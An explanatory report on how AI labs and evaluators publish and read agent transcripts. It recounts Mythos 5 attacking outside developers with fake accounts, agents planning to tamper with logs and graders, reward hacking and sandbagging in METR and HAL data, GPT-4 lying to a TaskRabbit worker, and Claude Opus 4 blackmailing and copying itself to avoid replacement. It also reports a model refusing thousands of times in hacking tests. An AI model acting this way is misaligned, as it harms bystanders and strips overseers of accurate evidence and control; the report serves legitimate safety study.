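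Anthropic disclosed details about training that no transcript could have revealed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic released the version trained without these exercises because staff found it much more usable and the two had scored about the same on alignment tests. It now considers this a mistake. The disclosure may be more useful to other labs than the log of the attack, because it identifies a decision they could avoid.

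### How outsiders can recover redacted details

Neither of Anthropic's two reports on the incidents names the package or the security company whose credentials the model used. But the package appeared on PyPI, a public registry that makes data about uploads and downloads available to researchers. Security companies also scan new packages, and many publish lists of malicious ones so that customers can check whether they installed any.

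Anthropic's reports give a fairly specific description to compare with those records. Mythos 5 published three versions of the package, fifteen systems installed it, and PyPI removed it in less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies, so several of those companies may still have a copy. If a transcript included even one distinctive line of the package's code, a company with a copy could match that line immediately.

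In its September report, Anthropic first wrote that the package had been online for about 90 minutes, then corrected this to less than an hour the next day. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* repeats the earlier figure. The correction gives all readers better information, but it could also help someone identify the package, so accuracy can work against concealment.

Naming the package would probably do little harm, because PyPI has removed it, and would help other organisations check whether they had installed it. Naming the security company would be riskier, because its scanner leaked working credentials. A list of malicious packages would not identify the company, but an address or database name left in the transcript might. Labs should therefore remove any detail that a reader could combine with outside records to identify a victim.

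Public records can also help prove a lab's account. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service, reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt after the summer's incidents. A transcript alone can't dispel that suspicion because the lab supplies it, but a registry's own record of the same package at the same time is much harder to dismiss.

Quotations create a similar problem. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. AISI did not name the project or its maintainer. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". If the model posted that sentence publicly, anyone with an archive of GitHub comments could search for it and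 find the maintainer, even after GitHub had deleted the original.

A paraphrase would be safer there, although it loses the tone. Private reasoning carries less of this risk because readers can't find it by searching an outside archive. OpenAI restricted its agents' reasoning more tightly than their messages, but a lab trying to protect bystanders would often have reason to restrict the messages more tightly.

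### The AI Security Institute's two reports

AISI found the GitHub attack on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It published its *Incident Report* on August 4. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

The report covers 122 runs by seven models and counts 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI also states how many runs each of these two models made, so readers can work out that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. Readers cannot work out how often attacks happen from Anthropic's transcript, because it records only one.

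AISI grouped the actions into four kinds of behaviour. The most serious was the attempt to plant code, in which Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure the maintainer. Others included leaving public messages that offered to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge. AISI's post paraphrases all this and refers readers to a technical report, which Out-Law says is 35 pages long. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub what had happened and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted.

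AISI was also more careful than Anthropic about what the model believed, writing that the evidence so far was mixed and that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. Anthropic had given a firmer answer five days earlier and later had to withdraw it. A summary can be trustworthy without the transcript if its writers claim only what they know.

AISI's second report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), appeared on October 23 and examined the GitHub run with a method close to Anthropic's. When a run becomes too long for the model's working memory, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise,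 then let the model continue with simulated tools.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even after all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Anthropic separately analysed the same run, and its results suggest that the timing of edits matters. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from early points. The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, evidence that the developers were real made the model stop in only 5% of replays. AISI started its re-runs when the model was about to submit the malicious code, which may be why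 AISI's edits had so little effect.

AISI did not publish the transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues print short passages of reasoning, with bracketed placeholders for removed names, and state whether each passage comes from the model's private reasoning or its answer to a question. They describe many as "cherry-picked for clarity from a small number of random examples". Readers therefore know that those passages are unusually clear and that the researchers did not search the whole record for the most alarming ones.

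The researchers also explain how they judged the model's reasoning, which lets readers disagree with them. They compiled 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In one, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid arguments they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which is mainly why they suspect motivated reasoning rather than ordinary error.

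They had the full reasoning of every model they tested, including OpenAI's, but the body of the report includes reasoning only from Anthropic's models. That may reflect the subject of the investigation, OpenAI's reluctance to release such text, or both.

A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the original GitHub transcript, while a larger group at both organisations saw a version with placeholders in place of the sensitive information. All of the report's results come from the original, so placeholders could not have changed the model's behaviour, but nobody outside the small group could fully repeat the experiments.

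AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and got very different figures from Anthropic's. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic had reported severe harm from the two newer models in about a third of runs. The tests used different scenarios and counted different things. AISI counted only the last stage of an attack, while Anthropic included earlier steps such as faking an identity. A reader who saw only one figure for Mythos 5.1 could conclude that the problem was almost solved or still serious, depending on which figure it was. A sample of transcripts from each test would let readers see how much of the gap comes from the difference in what was counted.

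The newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become better behaved or better at recognising such tests. More transcripts would not resolve this doubt.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic has also given METR access that the public lacks. In July it said it was discussing an outside review with METR, including access to all the transcripts and the ability to run the relevant models. By September the two had signed an eight-week agreement, which they could extend if both agreed. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, whom Anthropic would allow to share confidential information. AISI also arranged to give METR the transcripts that AISI held.

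These terms are broader than the ones OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation. METR has the model and the original transcripts, so it can repeat the resampling, which readers of the public transcript cannot do. It can also investigate the January incident, which Anthropic had examined only briefly. Its access extends beyond the known incidents, so it can check whether Anthropic's searches missed anything, as the first search did.

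Anthropic's announcement describes what METR may see but not what Anthropic may remove from METR's findings before publication. In the OpenAI investigation, what the company could remove determined how much of the evidence the public could read.

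## Published agent logs and what outside researchers found in them

METR could read OpenAI's transcripts, and later Anthropic's, because the companies invited it to. Several public archives contain logs that anyone can read. Most of these logs come from tests of ordinary work, such as repairing software or handling airline bookings, so they offer attackers little help. But they can show whether readers find mistakes that aren't visible in the scores, and whether those readers are outsiders.

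### Errors that readers found in public archives

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, is a Princeton University project that compares AI agents under standard conditions. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reported 21,730 runs by nine models on nine tests and released all the logs. The runs cost about $40,000. The *HAL* site now lists 26,597 runs. None of the nine tests covers hacking or weapons.

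The team had GPT-5 search 2,184 transcripts from four of the tests for behaviour such as ignoring instructions or gaming the test. People then checked 116 of the runs GPT-5 had flagged and agreed with it on 87% to 100% of them, depending on the test. GPT-5 therefore raised few false alarms, but the check could not show how much it had missed, which the team considered much harder to measure in such long transcripts.

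On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the search found eight cases in which an agent had located the test's answers online. A copied answer gets the same score as a researched one. On TAU-bench, where agents handle requests from simulated airline customers, an agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. That run scored zero, the same score an agent would have received for doing nothing.

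The team also found a fault in its own results through the logs. One of its TAU-bench agents came with worked examples that included questions from the test itself. The team had spent about $1,000 on the runs before it noticed, and it discarded the results. The examples came from the benchmark's official code, so anyone else who used that agent would have had the same problem.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later re-examined the airline test with 13 models in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They had AI judges decide whether each answer deserved credit without seeing the test's grade, then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. When they removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that a model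 could be expected to solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two averages imply that models consistently solved less than 2% of the removed tasks, so dropping them was bound to nearly double the score. The researchers had also begun their search with tasks that almost every agent failed. The result therefore depends on whether the removed tasks were faulty or merely hard. Kirgis and colleagues later learned that Cuadron and colleagues had already reported many of the same faults, which makes the finding more credible.

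SWE-bench tests whether agents can repair real bugs in open-source software. The agent receives the code as it stood before the repair, and a program runs the project's tests on the agent's version. In 2025, the AI researchers Jacob Kahn, Felix Kreuk and others reported that agents could look up the repair, a case Kirgis and colleagues also cite. The code came with its history in Git, the tool programmers usually use to record changes, and that history still included some changes made after the bug report. An agent could search it for the fix and copy it. SWE-bench's maintainers had tried to hide the later changes but missed some. They corrected the mistake, which they thought had gone unnoticed partly because only recent models seemed to exploit it.

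No one could have detected the copying from the scores, because a copied repair passes the same tests as an original one. A model that was better at searching the history would have looked like a better programmer.

Agents can also find fixes outside the test environment. In 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, examined runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on coding tests. In 57% of the runs, the model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the Git history. One task used a 2019 bug in a program called jq, but the testers had built the environment after the bug was fixed. An agent could therefore get a clue from the environment that a fix existed, even without looking anything up.

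METR runs a public viewer for transcripts from its tests. It also released a labelled collection called MALT, for which it gathered 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks (METR, 2025). Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them and confirmed 103 cases of reward hacking that METR had not prompted. In reward hacking, a model tries to get a good score by bypassing the rules of the task. In one case, a model had to speed up a program that trains another model, but it skipped the training and presented the original model as the result.

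Scores helped somewhat here, because an implausibly good result gave METR a reason to open the log. METR also used keyword searches and AI classifiers, and people reviewed every case before including it.

Other readers could probably find more. METR presumes that the 8,229 transcripts nobody reviewed are harmless, but estimates that 6% of them, or roughly 490 runs, are mislabeled. Not all of those would involve reward hacking.

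METR also tested AI monitors on the collection's transcripts, with and without the model's reasoning. Access to the reasoning made little difference to whether the monitors caught reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the agent's code. But it was essential for catching sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A lab that removes all the reasoning may therefore leave readers enough evidence to detect reward hacking but almost none to detect sandbagging.

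That comparison has a weakness, because METR had instructed the models to sandbag. The models' reasoning often mentioned the instruction, so METR had Claude Sonnet 4 edit out those mentions, and it put every reasoning trace in the collection through the same process. METR explains the procedure and found no incorrect edits in the hundred runs it checked, but researchers who use the collection to study how models reason should remember that the traces were edited.

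In most of these cases, researchers were reading logs from their own tests, which supports reading transcripts more than it supports publishing them. The SWE-bench discovery is better evidence for publication, because people outside the team that maintained the test found the fault. The maintainers then began building a searchable website for the logs so that more people would read them. Kirgis and colleagues also read hundreds of public logs from several leaderboards to compile their catalogue of ways that scores can be misleading.

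### What pass rates hid in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests

The AI Security Institute's study of 6,390 transcripts concerns a dangerous ability, but the institute kept the tasks private. The study is therefore evidence of what scores leave out, but not of what outside readers can find in transcripts.

According to UK AISI's full account, the nine models came from two developers, which it calls A and B, and had been released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model made ten attempts at each of the 71 tasks. It worked in an isolated Linux system with five tools, including one for submitting the flag, and had unlimited guesses. An attempt ended when the model submitted the correct flag, filled its working memory or used 2.5 million tokens. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

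The researchers read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks, then used programs to count messages and tool calls across all the transcripts. About 30% of the transcripts from a model they call B4 were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

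The pass rate counted all those attempts as failures. The institute concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried. This is a serious gap in a dangerous capability test, because an attacker who got around the refusals might get much more from the model than its score suggests.

Other models failed for different reasons. On ten unsolved tasks, three of developer B's models often stopped using their tools and instead wrote that the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. Developer A's reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the institute had set it to "high". Different prompts or settings might have helped, but the testers could not have known which to change from a low pass rate alone.

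The AI Security Institute's own summary attributes the 10% refusal rate and the 30% rate of policy warnings to two different agents, but in the full study both figures are for one model, B5. The summary also omits B4's refusals, which were about three times as common as B5's.

The full study also has limits. The researchers used a language model to label messages from a subset of the runs and accepted its labels as accurate. The count of B4's refusals is more reliable than those labels because it came from a simple text search that anyone with the transcripts could repeat. The researchers also did not test whether better prompts would have overcome the refusals or kept the other models working.

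### Transcripts that only models have time to read

An agent's log can now be far longer than anything in that study. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a run in which agents generated almost 13 million tokens. Reading it all at an ordinary speed would take one person roughly four months of full-time work.

In October 2026, the institute released Transect, an open-source tool, to make such logs manageable. It arranges a run on a timeline and uses two kinds of program, called scanners, to describe what happened. Structural scanners extract facts already in the log, such as when a person sent a message or how many tokens an agent used. Judged scanners use a language model to assign labels from a list the researchers defined beforehand. Readers can click any label to see the passage it came from.

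In the example, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to research a machine-learning problem and write a paper about it. It delegated work to other agents 79 times, and those agents generated 89% of the text. Transect divided the lead agent's work into 580 steps, and Opus 4.7, the same model that did the work, labelled each step five times. Only two steps were labelled as forming hypotheses. That fits the conclusion of the group that ran the test that agents wrote thorough accounts of negative results but had few new ideas.

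The judge gave the same label all five times for about 82% of the steps. Pilditch and colleagues warn that this agreement shows only that the judge is consistent. A model with the wrong idea of what counts as a hypothesis could make the same mistake five times. Each time, the judge also gave a step only one main label, so it may have missed hypotheses the agent formed while doing something else. To check for these errors, the researchers would need people to label a sample of the steps independently.

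Structural scanners avoid this problem. The researchers looked up the 46 references in the agent's paper in three public registries and confirmed 20 of them. Eight more had matching titles, and 18 remained unconfirmed. In a human-written paper on the same research problem, only four of 69 references remained unconfirmed. A missing entry does not prove that a reference is invented, but anyone can repeat the search without relying on a model's judgment.

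Some critics object that if models read the logs, someone must then evaluate those models. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a long task. They also consider it cheaper than running more tests. Their reply is reasonable for narrow questions, such as whether an agent opened the answer file, but less convincing for questions about motive or deception. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR described the AI agents it had to rely on as "often-unreliable".

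The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses AI tools to search its transcripts for cheating, as its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains. Publishing a long transcript is less useful when even evaluators depend on models to read their logs. Outsiders can check a quoted passage, but most will need a model to choose which passages to check, and two groups that use the same model may repeat its mistakes.

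### Three ways to check a result

Researchers may want to check someone's interpretation of a log, check the run's score, or find out whether the result would happen again. A transcript contains most of what they need to check an interpretation, but only a small part of what they need to repeat a test.

| Aim | What researchers need besides the transcript |
|---|---|
| Check someone's reading of the log | Any instructions to the agent that the log omits, the method used to select runs, and the definitions behind any labels. If a model did the reading, its version, prompts and stored answers. |
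| Score the run again | The agent's finished work, such as the repaired code, along with the grading rules and the correct answer or a qualified person to judge it. |
| Run the test again | All prompts, the tools and software around the model, a working test environment, the same model version and settings, the limit on tokens or time, and the number of attempts. |

Pilditch and colleagues analysed a log from another group's test to check an interpretation. If researchers save the judge model's answers, others can examine them without paying to run a model on all the material again. A second run may produce different labels, even with the same judge.

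Rescoring a saved run can reveal a great deal with little effort. METR (2026) took code fixes by five models from Epoch AI's public SWE-bench results and asked the software's maintainers whether they would accept them. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. METR did not have to run the models again, because Epoch AI had kept their work. Epoch AI's log viewer also includes the full prompt (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

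Rescoring can also raise a model's score. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the automatic grader scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8%. The HAL team corrected grading errors by hand, which raised the score to 95.5%, and declared the benchmark solved.

Running a test again is much harder, because a researcher could follow the published instructions exactly and still test something different. The HAL team found that one outside provider had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version, under the same name, on the day that version came out. Another service could answer successive requests with copies of a model that stored its numbers at different precision, which can affect the results. OpenAI does not disclose how much reasoning its "low", "medium" and "high" settings allow.

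UK AISI found that tests with a fixed computing budget can understate what a model can do, including on hacking tasks. Cost also limits who can repeat the work. The HAL team decided not to run one model on one of its web browsing tests because it expected the run to cost about $20,000.

Researchers also need to know how many attempts the model made and how the testers combined them. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a task on each attempt. It has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only about a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The AI Security Institute used the first kind of measure for its hacking tests, while Kirgis and colleagues used the second for TAU-bench. The HAL team could afford only one run for most of its combinations of model and test. If another group got a somewhat different score, it could not easily tell whether the difference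 came from an error or from chance.

### How publication can spoil a test

A transcript of a successful run is a worked solution, so it can cause contamination if it enters a model's training data. This can happen without the developer intending it, because automated programs collect much of the training text from the web.

There is some evidence that models saw SWE-bench tasks in training. Earlier research compared how well models repaired code in different tests, and found that performance fell by as much as 47 percentage points on projects in other programming languages, such as C#. The drop is consistent with the models having seen the tasks, although they may simply be worse at those languages. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025), which reviews that research, instead tested whether models could find the code that needed repair from very little information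 about the bug. The paper argues that this method gives stronger evidence that models saw the SWE-bench tasks themselves, and not just the popular open-source projects they came from.

An agent with internet access can find a test question and its answer during the run, which Scale Labs calls "search-time contamination." Its researchers found Hugging Face, which hosts many test datasets, among the sources in agents' logs. This also affects dangerous capability tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite a CAISI finding that agents had looked up the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs. A lab that missed these lookups would overestimate its model's hacking ability.

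METR limited the risk of releasing MALT by publishing only transcripts of tasks that were already public. It published 7,179 transcripts and withheld the other 3,740, which covered 234 tasks. It invited researchers who would benefit from the full collection to write to it, so outsiders may still be able to use the withheld ones.

The HAL team encrypts its logs before publishing them and provides the decryption program on the same page. This keeps the readable text away from simple programs that copy everything they find, while any researcher can decrypt it in a few steps. The encryption offers little protection against an agent that can use a command line, since the agent could follow the same steps.

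Another defence is a canary string, a long random code placed in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, it was probably trained on the test. But filtering works only if developers search for the code and everyone who copies the material keeps it. A blog post that quotes half a transcript will probably omit it. A canary also doesn't prevent an agent from finding the answer during a run.

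Agents can use published information about how a test works, even if the answers stay secret. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a model to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended software flaw to obtain its flags. According to METR, they based this expectation on their reading of the published ExploitGym paper. OpenAI had not implemented that check for these runs, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received credit.

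The agents planned how to get around the check. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they thought the grader would find where the flag first appeared in that agent's log. They looked for ways to replace the software they were supposed to attack, alter their logs or interfere with the grader. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work.

Withholding transcripts would not have prevented this, because the agents relied on a paper. The paper's description of the check may have discouraged them from simply submitting the flag. But it also gave them a reason to tamper with the evidence, and a more detailed account of the grader would have made the tampering easier to plan. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that logs include the grader's rules and decisions, which outside researchers need to check a score. While a test is still in use, a lab could give those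 details to approved researchers, then publish them once it retires the test. Kirgis and colleagues also support controlled access and redaction where publication would spoil a test, reveal trade secrets or violate someone's privacy.

### The flaw in METR's transcript viewer

An archive can also expose material its owner never meant to publish. METR (2026) disclosed in an August 31 security update that its public transcript viewer had contained a way to reach unpublished data.

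METR sorts its data into four categories by sensitivity. The least sensitive is material it has already published, such as transcripts in the viewer. The second category covers unpublished results and transcripts from public models. The third covers results and transcripts from private models, and any that include hidden chains of thought. The most sensitive category is confidential business information, such as how a company trains its models or what happened in an internal incident. The second and third categories also include METR's credentials for accessing the models.

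The viewer let outsiders send read-only queries to a database. By default they could see only public data, but a bug made it possible to reach unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold nothing above the second category, but METR had accidentally included some output from sensitive models, so the bug could have exposed material from the third category.

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to advanced AI models. The hackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses, and they briefly probed the part of the viewer with the bug. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated, then restored the viewer's query system a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found the bug and told METR, which took the system offline and paid a reward. METR found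 no sign that the hackers had discovered the bug or taken any unpublished data.

Earlier that year, in March, an attacker stole a METR key for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits. The theft did not involve the viewer, and METR again found no access to sensitive data.

METR now runs its public services on a separate system, so that a mistake in one of them cannot expose internal data. Smaller evaluators may find that hard to afford, but they can publish transcripts as a downloadable file instead of running a searchable viewer. Such a file, like the public part of MALT, has no connection to a private database. Someone still has to check the file before releasing it, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

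## GPT-4's TaskRabbit lie and Claude's blackmail: how the public read two excerpts

Researchers who use a public archive can open the log behind any score. Most other people hear about a test through a news story based on a sentence or two, and labs worry about what they will conclude. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a human worker that it was not a robot, and in a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Fuller accounts of both tests came out later, so we can check whether they corrected the first reports.

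### What GPT-4 did on TaskRabbit

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether the model could operate and copy itself without human help. OpenAI described one of these tests in five bullet points, which the forum thread *Is AI Training Itself a Recipe for Errors?* quotes. The model asks a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker jokingly asks whether it is a robot. "When prompted to reason out loud", the model writes, "I should not reveal that I am a robot." It then tells the worker it has a vision impairment, and the worker provides the answer.

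Reporters drew opposite conclusions from this. TechCentral, a technology news site, wrote that the bot "hit on the idea of lying to a human — all by itself". Futurism's *No, I’m not a robot* said the testers had prompted the model to hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. The confusion probably came from the phrase "when prompted to reason out loud", which seems to mean only that the testers had the model write down its reasoning.

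The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later published a six-page record of the run, *The TaskRabbit example*, because the excerpt had "received more attention than we anticipated". The record contradicts Futurism's version. It supports TechCentral's account of the lie itself, but also shows how much the testers had done to set up the situation.

| Step | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Deciding to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs | ARC, in the prompt |
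| Supplying a TaskRabbit account, the fake name "Mary Brown" and a debit card with $250 on it | ARC, in the prompt |
| Describing the job, choosing a worker and writing the messages | GPT-4 |
| Clicking, typing and taking screenshots | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| Deciding to ask the worker to solve a CAPTCHA | A researcher, who replaced GPT-4's reasoning with a hint |
| Claiming to have a vision impairment | GPT-4 |

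The researcher's hint matters most. The worker had already opened the 2Captcha account, the job ARC had set, when GPT-4 tried to log in and met another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 planned to pass it to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a line saying the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 went back to the worker. The worker asked about robots only in this later conversation, so without the hint GPT-4 might never have had a reason to lie. Yet OpenAI's first bullet point presented the request to the worker as the model's own idea.

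GPT-4 came up with the lie. The published record contains no instruction to deceive the worker, although the fake name suggested that GPT-4 should hide its identity. ARC redacted the exact wording of its standard prompt, so readers can't entirely rule out an instruction there. The attempt also failed, because the CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 had given the worker five stars and a 10% tip and gone back to the login page. OpenAI's version ended with the worker's answer, which made the attempt look successful.

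OpenAI could have covered all of this in two or three more sentences. Few people saw the details because they came out later, in a separate file. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* suggests that very few people have read that file, which its writer found through a link in another ARC report. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, on the same site, quotes a later retelling that calls the episode "maybe most frightening" and leaves out the researcher's part.

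Specialists missed the transcript too. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues complained that people retell the story without mentioning how much the researcher did. They also wrote that the transcript was not publicly available, though it had been online since at least April 2024.

### What Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail test

The TaskRabbit run tested what a model could do, whereas the blackmail test concerned what a model tends to do, which is harder to learn from one example. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Testers gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often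 threatened to expose the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement was more capable and shared its values.

Anthropic described the blackmail finding in three paragraphs, without a transcript. The third paragraph explained that the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, and that the testers had deliberately removed those options, so the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

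The most important context was public from the first day, a few lines below the 84% figure. Reporters often included it, but not in their headlines. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* explains the two options far into the article. Shibu's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Entrepreneur, 2025) mentions the choice between blackmail and deactivation just below a headline that warns readers about their own safety. Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025) also puts the words "fictional test" in the summary, not the headline. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) had one of the more accurate headlines, since the test had shown an ability.

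The BBC quoted Anthropic's statement that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit", but did not give the 84% figure. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84% in its headline. Both reports were accurate, because the behaviour was rare across Anthropic's testing and common in a scenario designed to produce it. But someone who read only one could conclude that the model almost never does this, or that it nearly always does.

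### Whether the fuller study corrected the coverage

In June 2025, Anthropic published a much larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These figures come from a scenario that combined the threat of shutdown with a conflict between the model's goals and the company's. When the researchers told models not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage, blackmail fell from 96% to 37%.

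The study also had Claude judge whether it was in a test. Claude blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% when it concluded that it was being tested. This large gap doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, since Claude reached its own conclusion in each run. Both figures are also far below 96%, so being asked the question may have changed what Claude did.

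This time Anthropic published excerpts, including Claude's message to a fictional executive: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." It also released its methods and code. Code is more useful than a transcript for studying a model's tendencies because other researchers can run the scenario hundreds of times and change one detail, for example by giving the model a third option.

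The added detail corrected some of the coverage. Readers of the May headlines could easily have assumed that the behaviour was unique to Claude, and the detail showed that it was not. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had set up the tests to force the model to act in certain ways. VentureBeat reported that the researchers had seen no such behaviour in real use, and quoted one of them as saying that permission barriers would largely prevent it.

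But the study also included a more dramatic scenario, which the researchers themselves considered highly contrived. In it, a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die, and most models did. VentureBeat wrote that models "deliberately chose harmful actions". *What Happens When AI Schemes Against Us*, which introduces a Bloomberg essay, opens with the question of whether a chatbot would kill you if it got the chance, and the answer that it probably would under the right circumstances.

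### Why an excerpt needs a rate

Anthropic's system card did include a transcript of another alarming behaviour, in which Claude Opus 4 copies itself to an outside server after finding evidence that its makers will put its replacement to work for the Wagner Group, a Russian military company. Anthropic saw this kind of copying in only "a few instances", and wrote in the caption that the evidence stretched "the limits of plausibility". A reader who looked only at the transcripts would learn about this rare behaviour but not about the blackmail, which occurred in 84% of runs.

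Suppose a lab runs two models 20,000 times each. The first threatens someone in 0.1% of runs and the second in 80%. If the lab publishes one threatening transcript from each model, the two transcripts could be identical.

| | True rate of 0.1% | True rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening transcripts in 20,000 runs | About 20 | About 16,000 |
| What one selected transcript proves | The model did it at least once | The model did it at least once |
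| Threatening transcripts expected in a random sample of 50 | 0.05 | 40 |
| Chance that the random sample contains none | 95% | Practically zero |

If the lab reports 20 cases in 20,000 runs, readers can work out that the rate is about 0.1%. Allowing for chance, it is probably between 0.06% and 0.15%. But readers have to trust the lab's count.

A random sample lets readers roughly check the reported rate. Fifty transcripts are enough to tell the two models apart and show what an ordinary run looks like, but far too few to measure a rare behaviour. A sample of that size with no threats is consistent with any rate up to about 6%. If the true rate were 0.1%, readers would need about 3,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding one threat. For rare behaviour, a lab should therefore also publish a few of the 20 cases, chosen at random, so readers can see whether the famous one is typical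 and whether the others should count. If half the cases turned out to be harmless, the rate would be half as high.

Even an exact rate applies only to the situation the lab tested. If a situation arises once in 100,000 conversations and a model resorts to blackmail in 80% of those cases, it will do so about eight times in a million conversations. Nobody knows how often anything like Anthropic's scenario arises in practice, so the 84% blackmail rate can't be converted into a risk for ordinary users.

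### The comparison with ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not share, is repeating a mistake from ape-language research. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to apes and collected impressive examples, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it, and funding for the field collapsed.

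Summerfield and colleagues think the AI research relies too much on striking examples and uses too few control conditions. In their view, alarming stories can disguise ordinary behaviour. For example, a model given contradictory instructions about shutting down may waver between them. It might waver in the same way if told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better, but nobody would call that an existential risk. They also object to language that assumes human motives, and counted 137 uses of the word "pretending" in one paper. They recommend that researchers describe the circumstances of each example and report how often the behaviour occurred.

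Some researchers who run these tests accept much of this but defend the use of single examples. They argue that one case is enough if a lab wants to know whether its model ever breaks a rule. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have made an honest mistake, and only a repeated pattern can show which.

That answer works well against the TaskRabbit story, which was a single run with a hint from a human partway through. It is weaker against the blackmail test, which Anthropic repeated many times and extended to 16 models. The better criticism of the blackmail test is that its scenario left so few options. Summerfield and colleagues write that the researchers "admit" this in supplementary materials, which is a little unfair, since Anthropic had described the same restriction prominently in its system card the month before.

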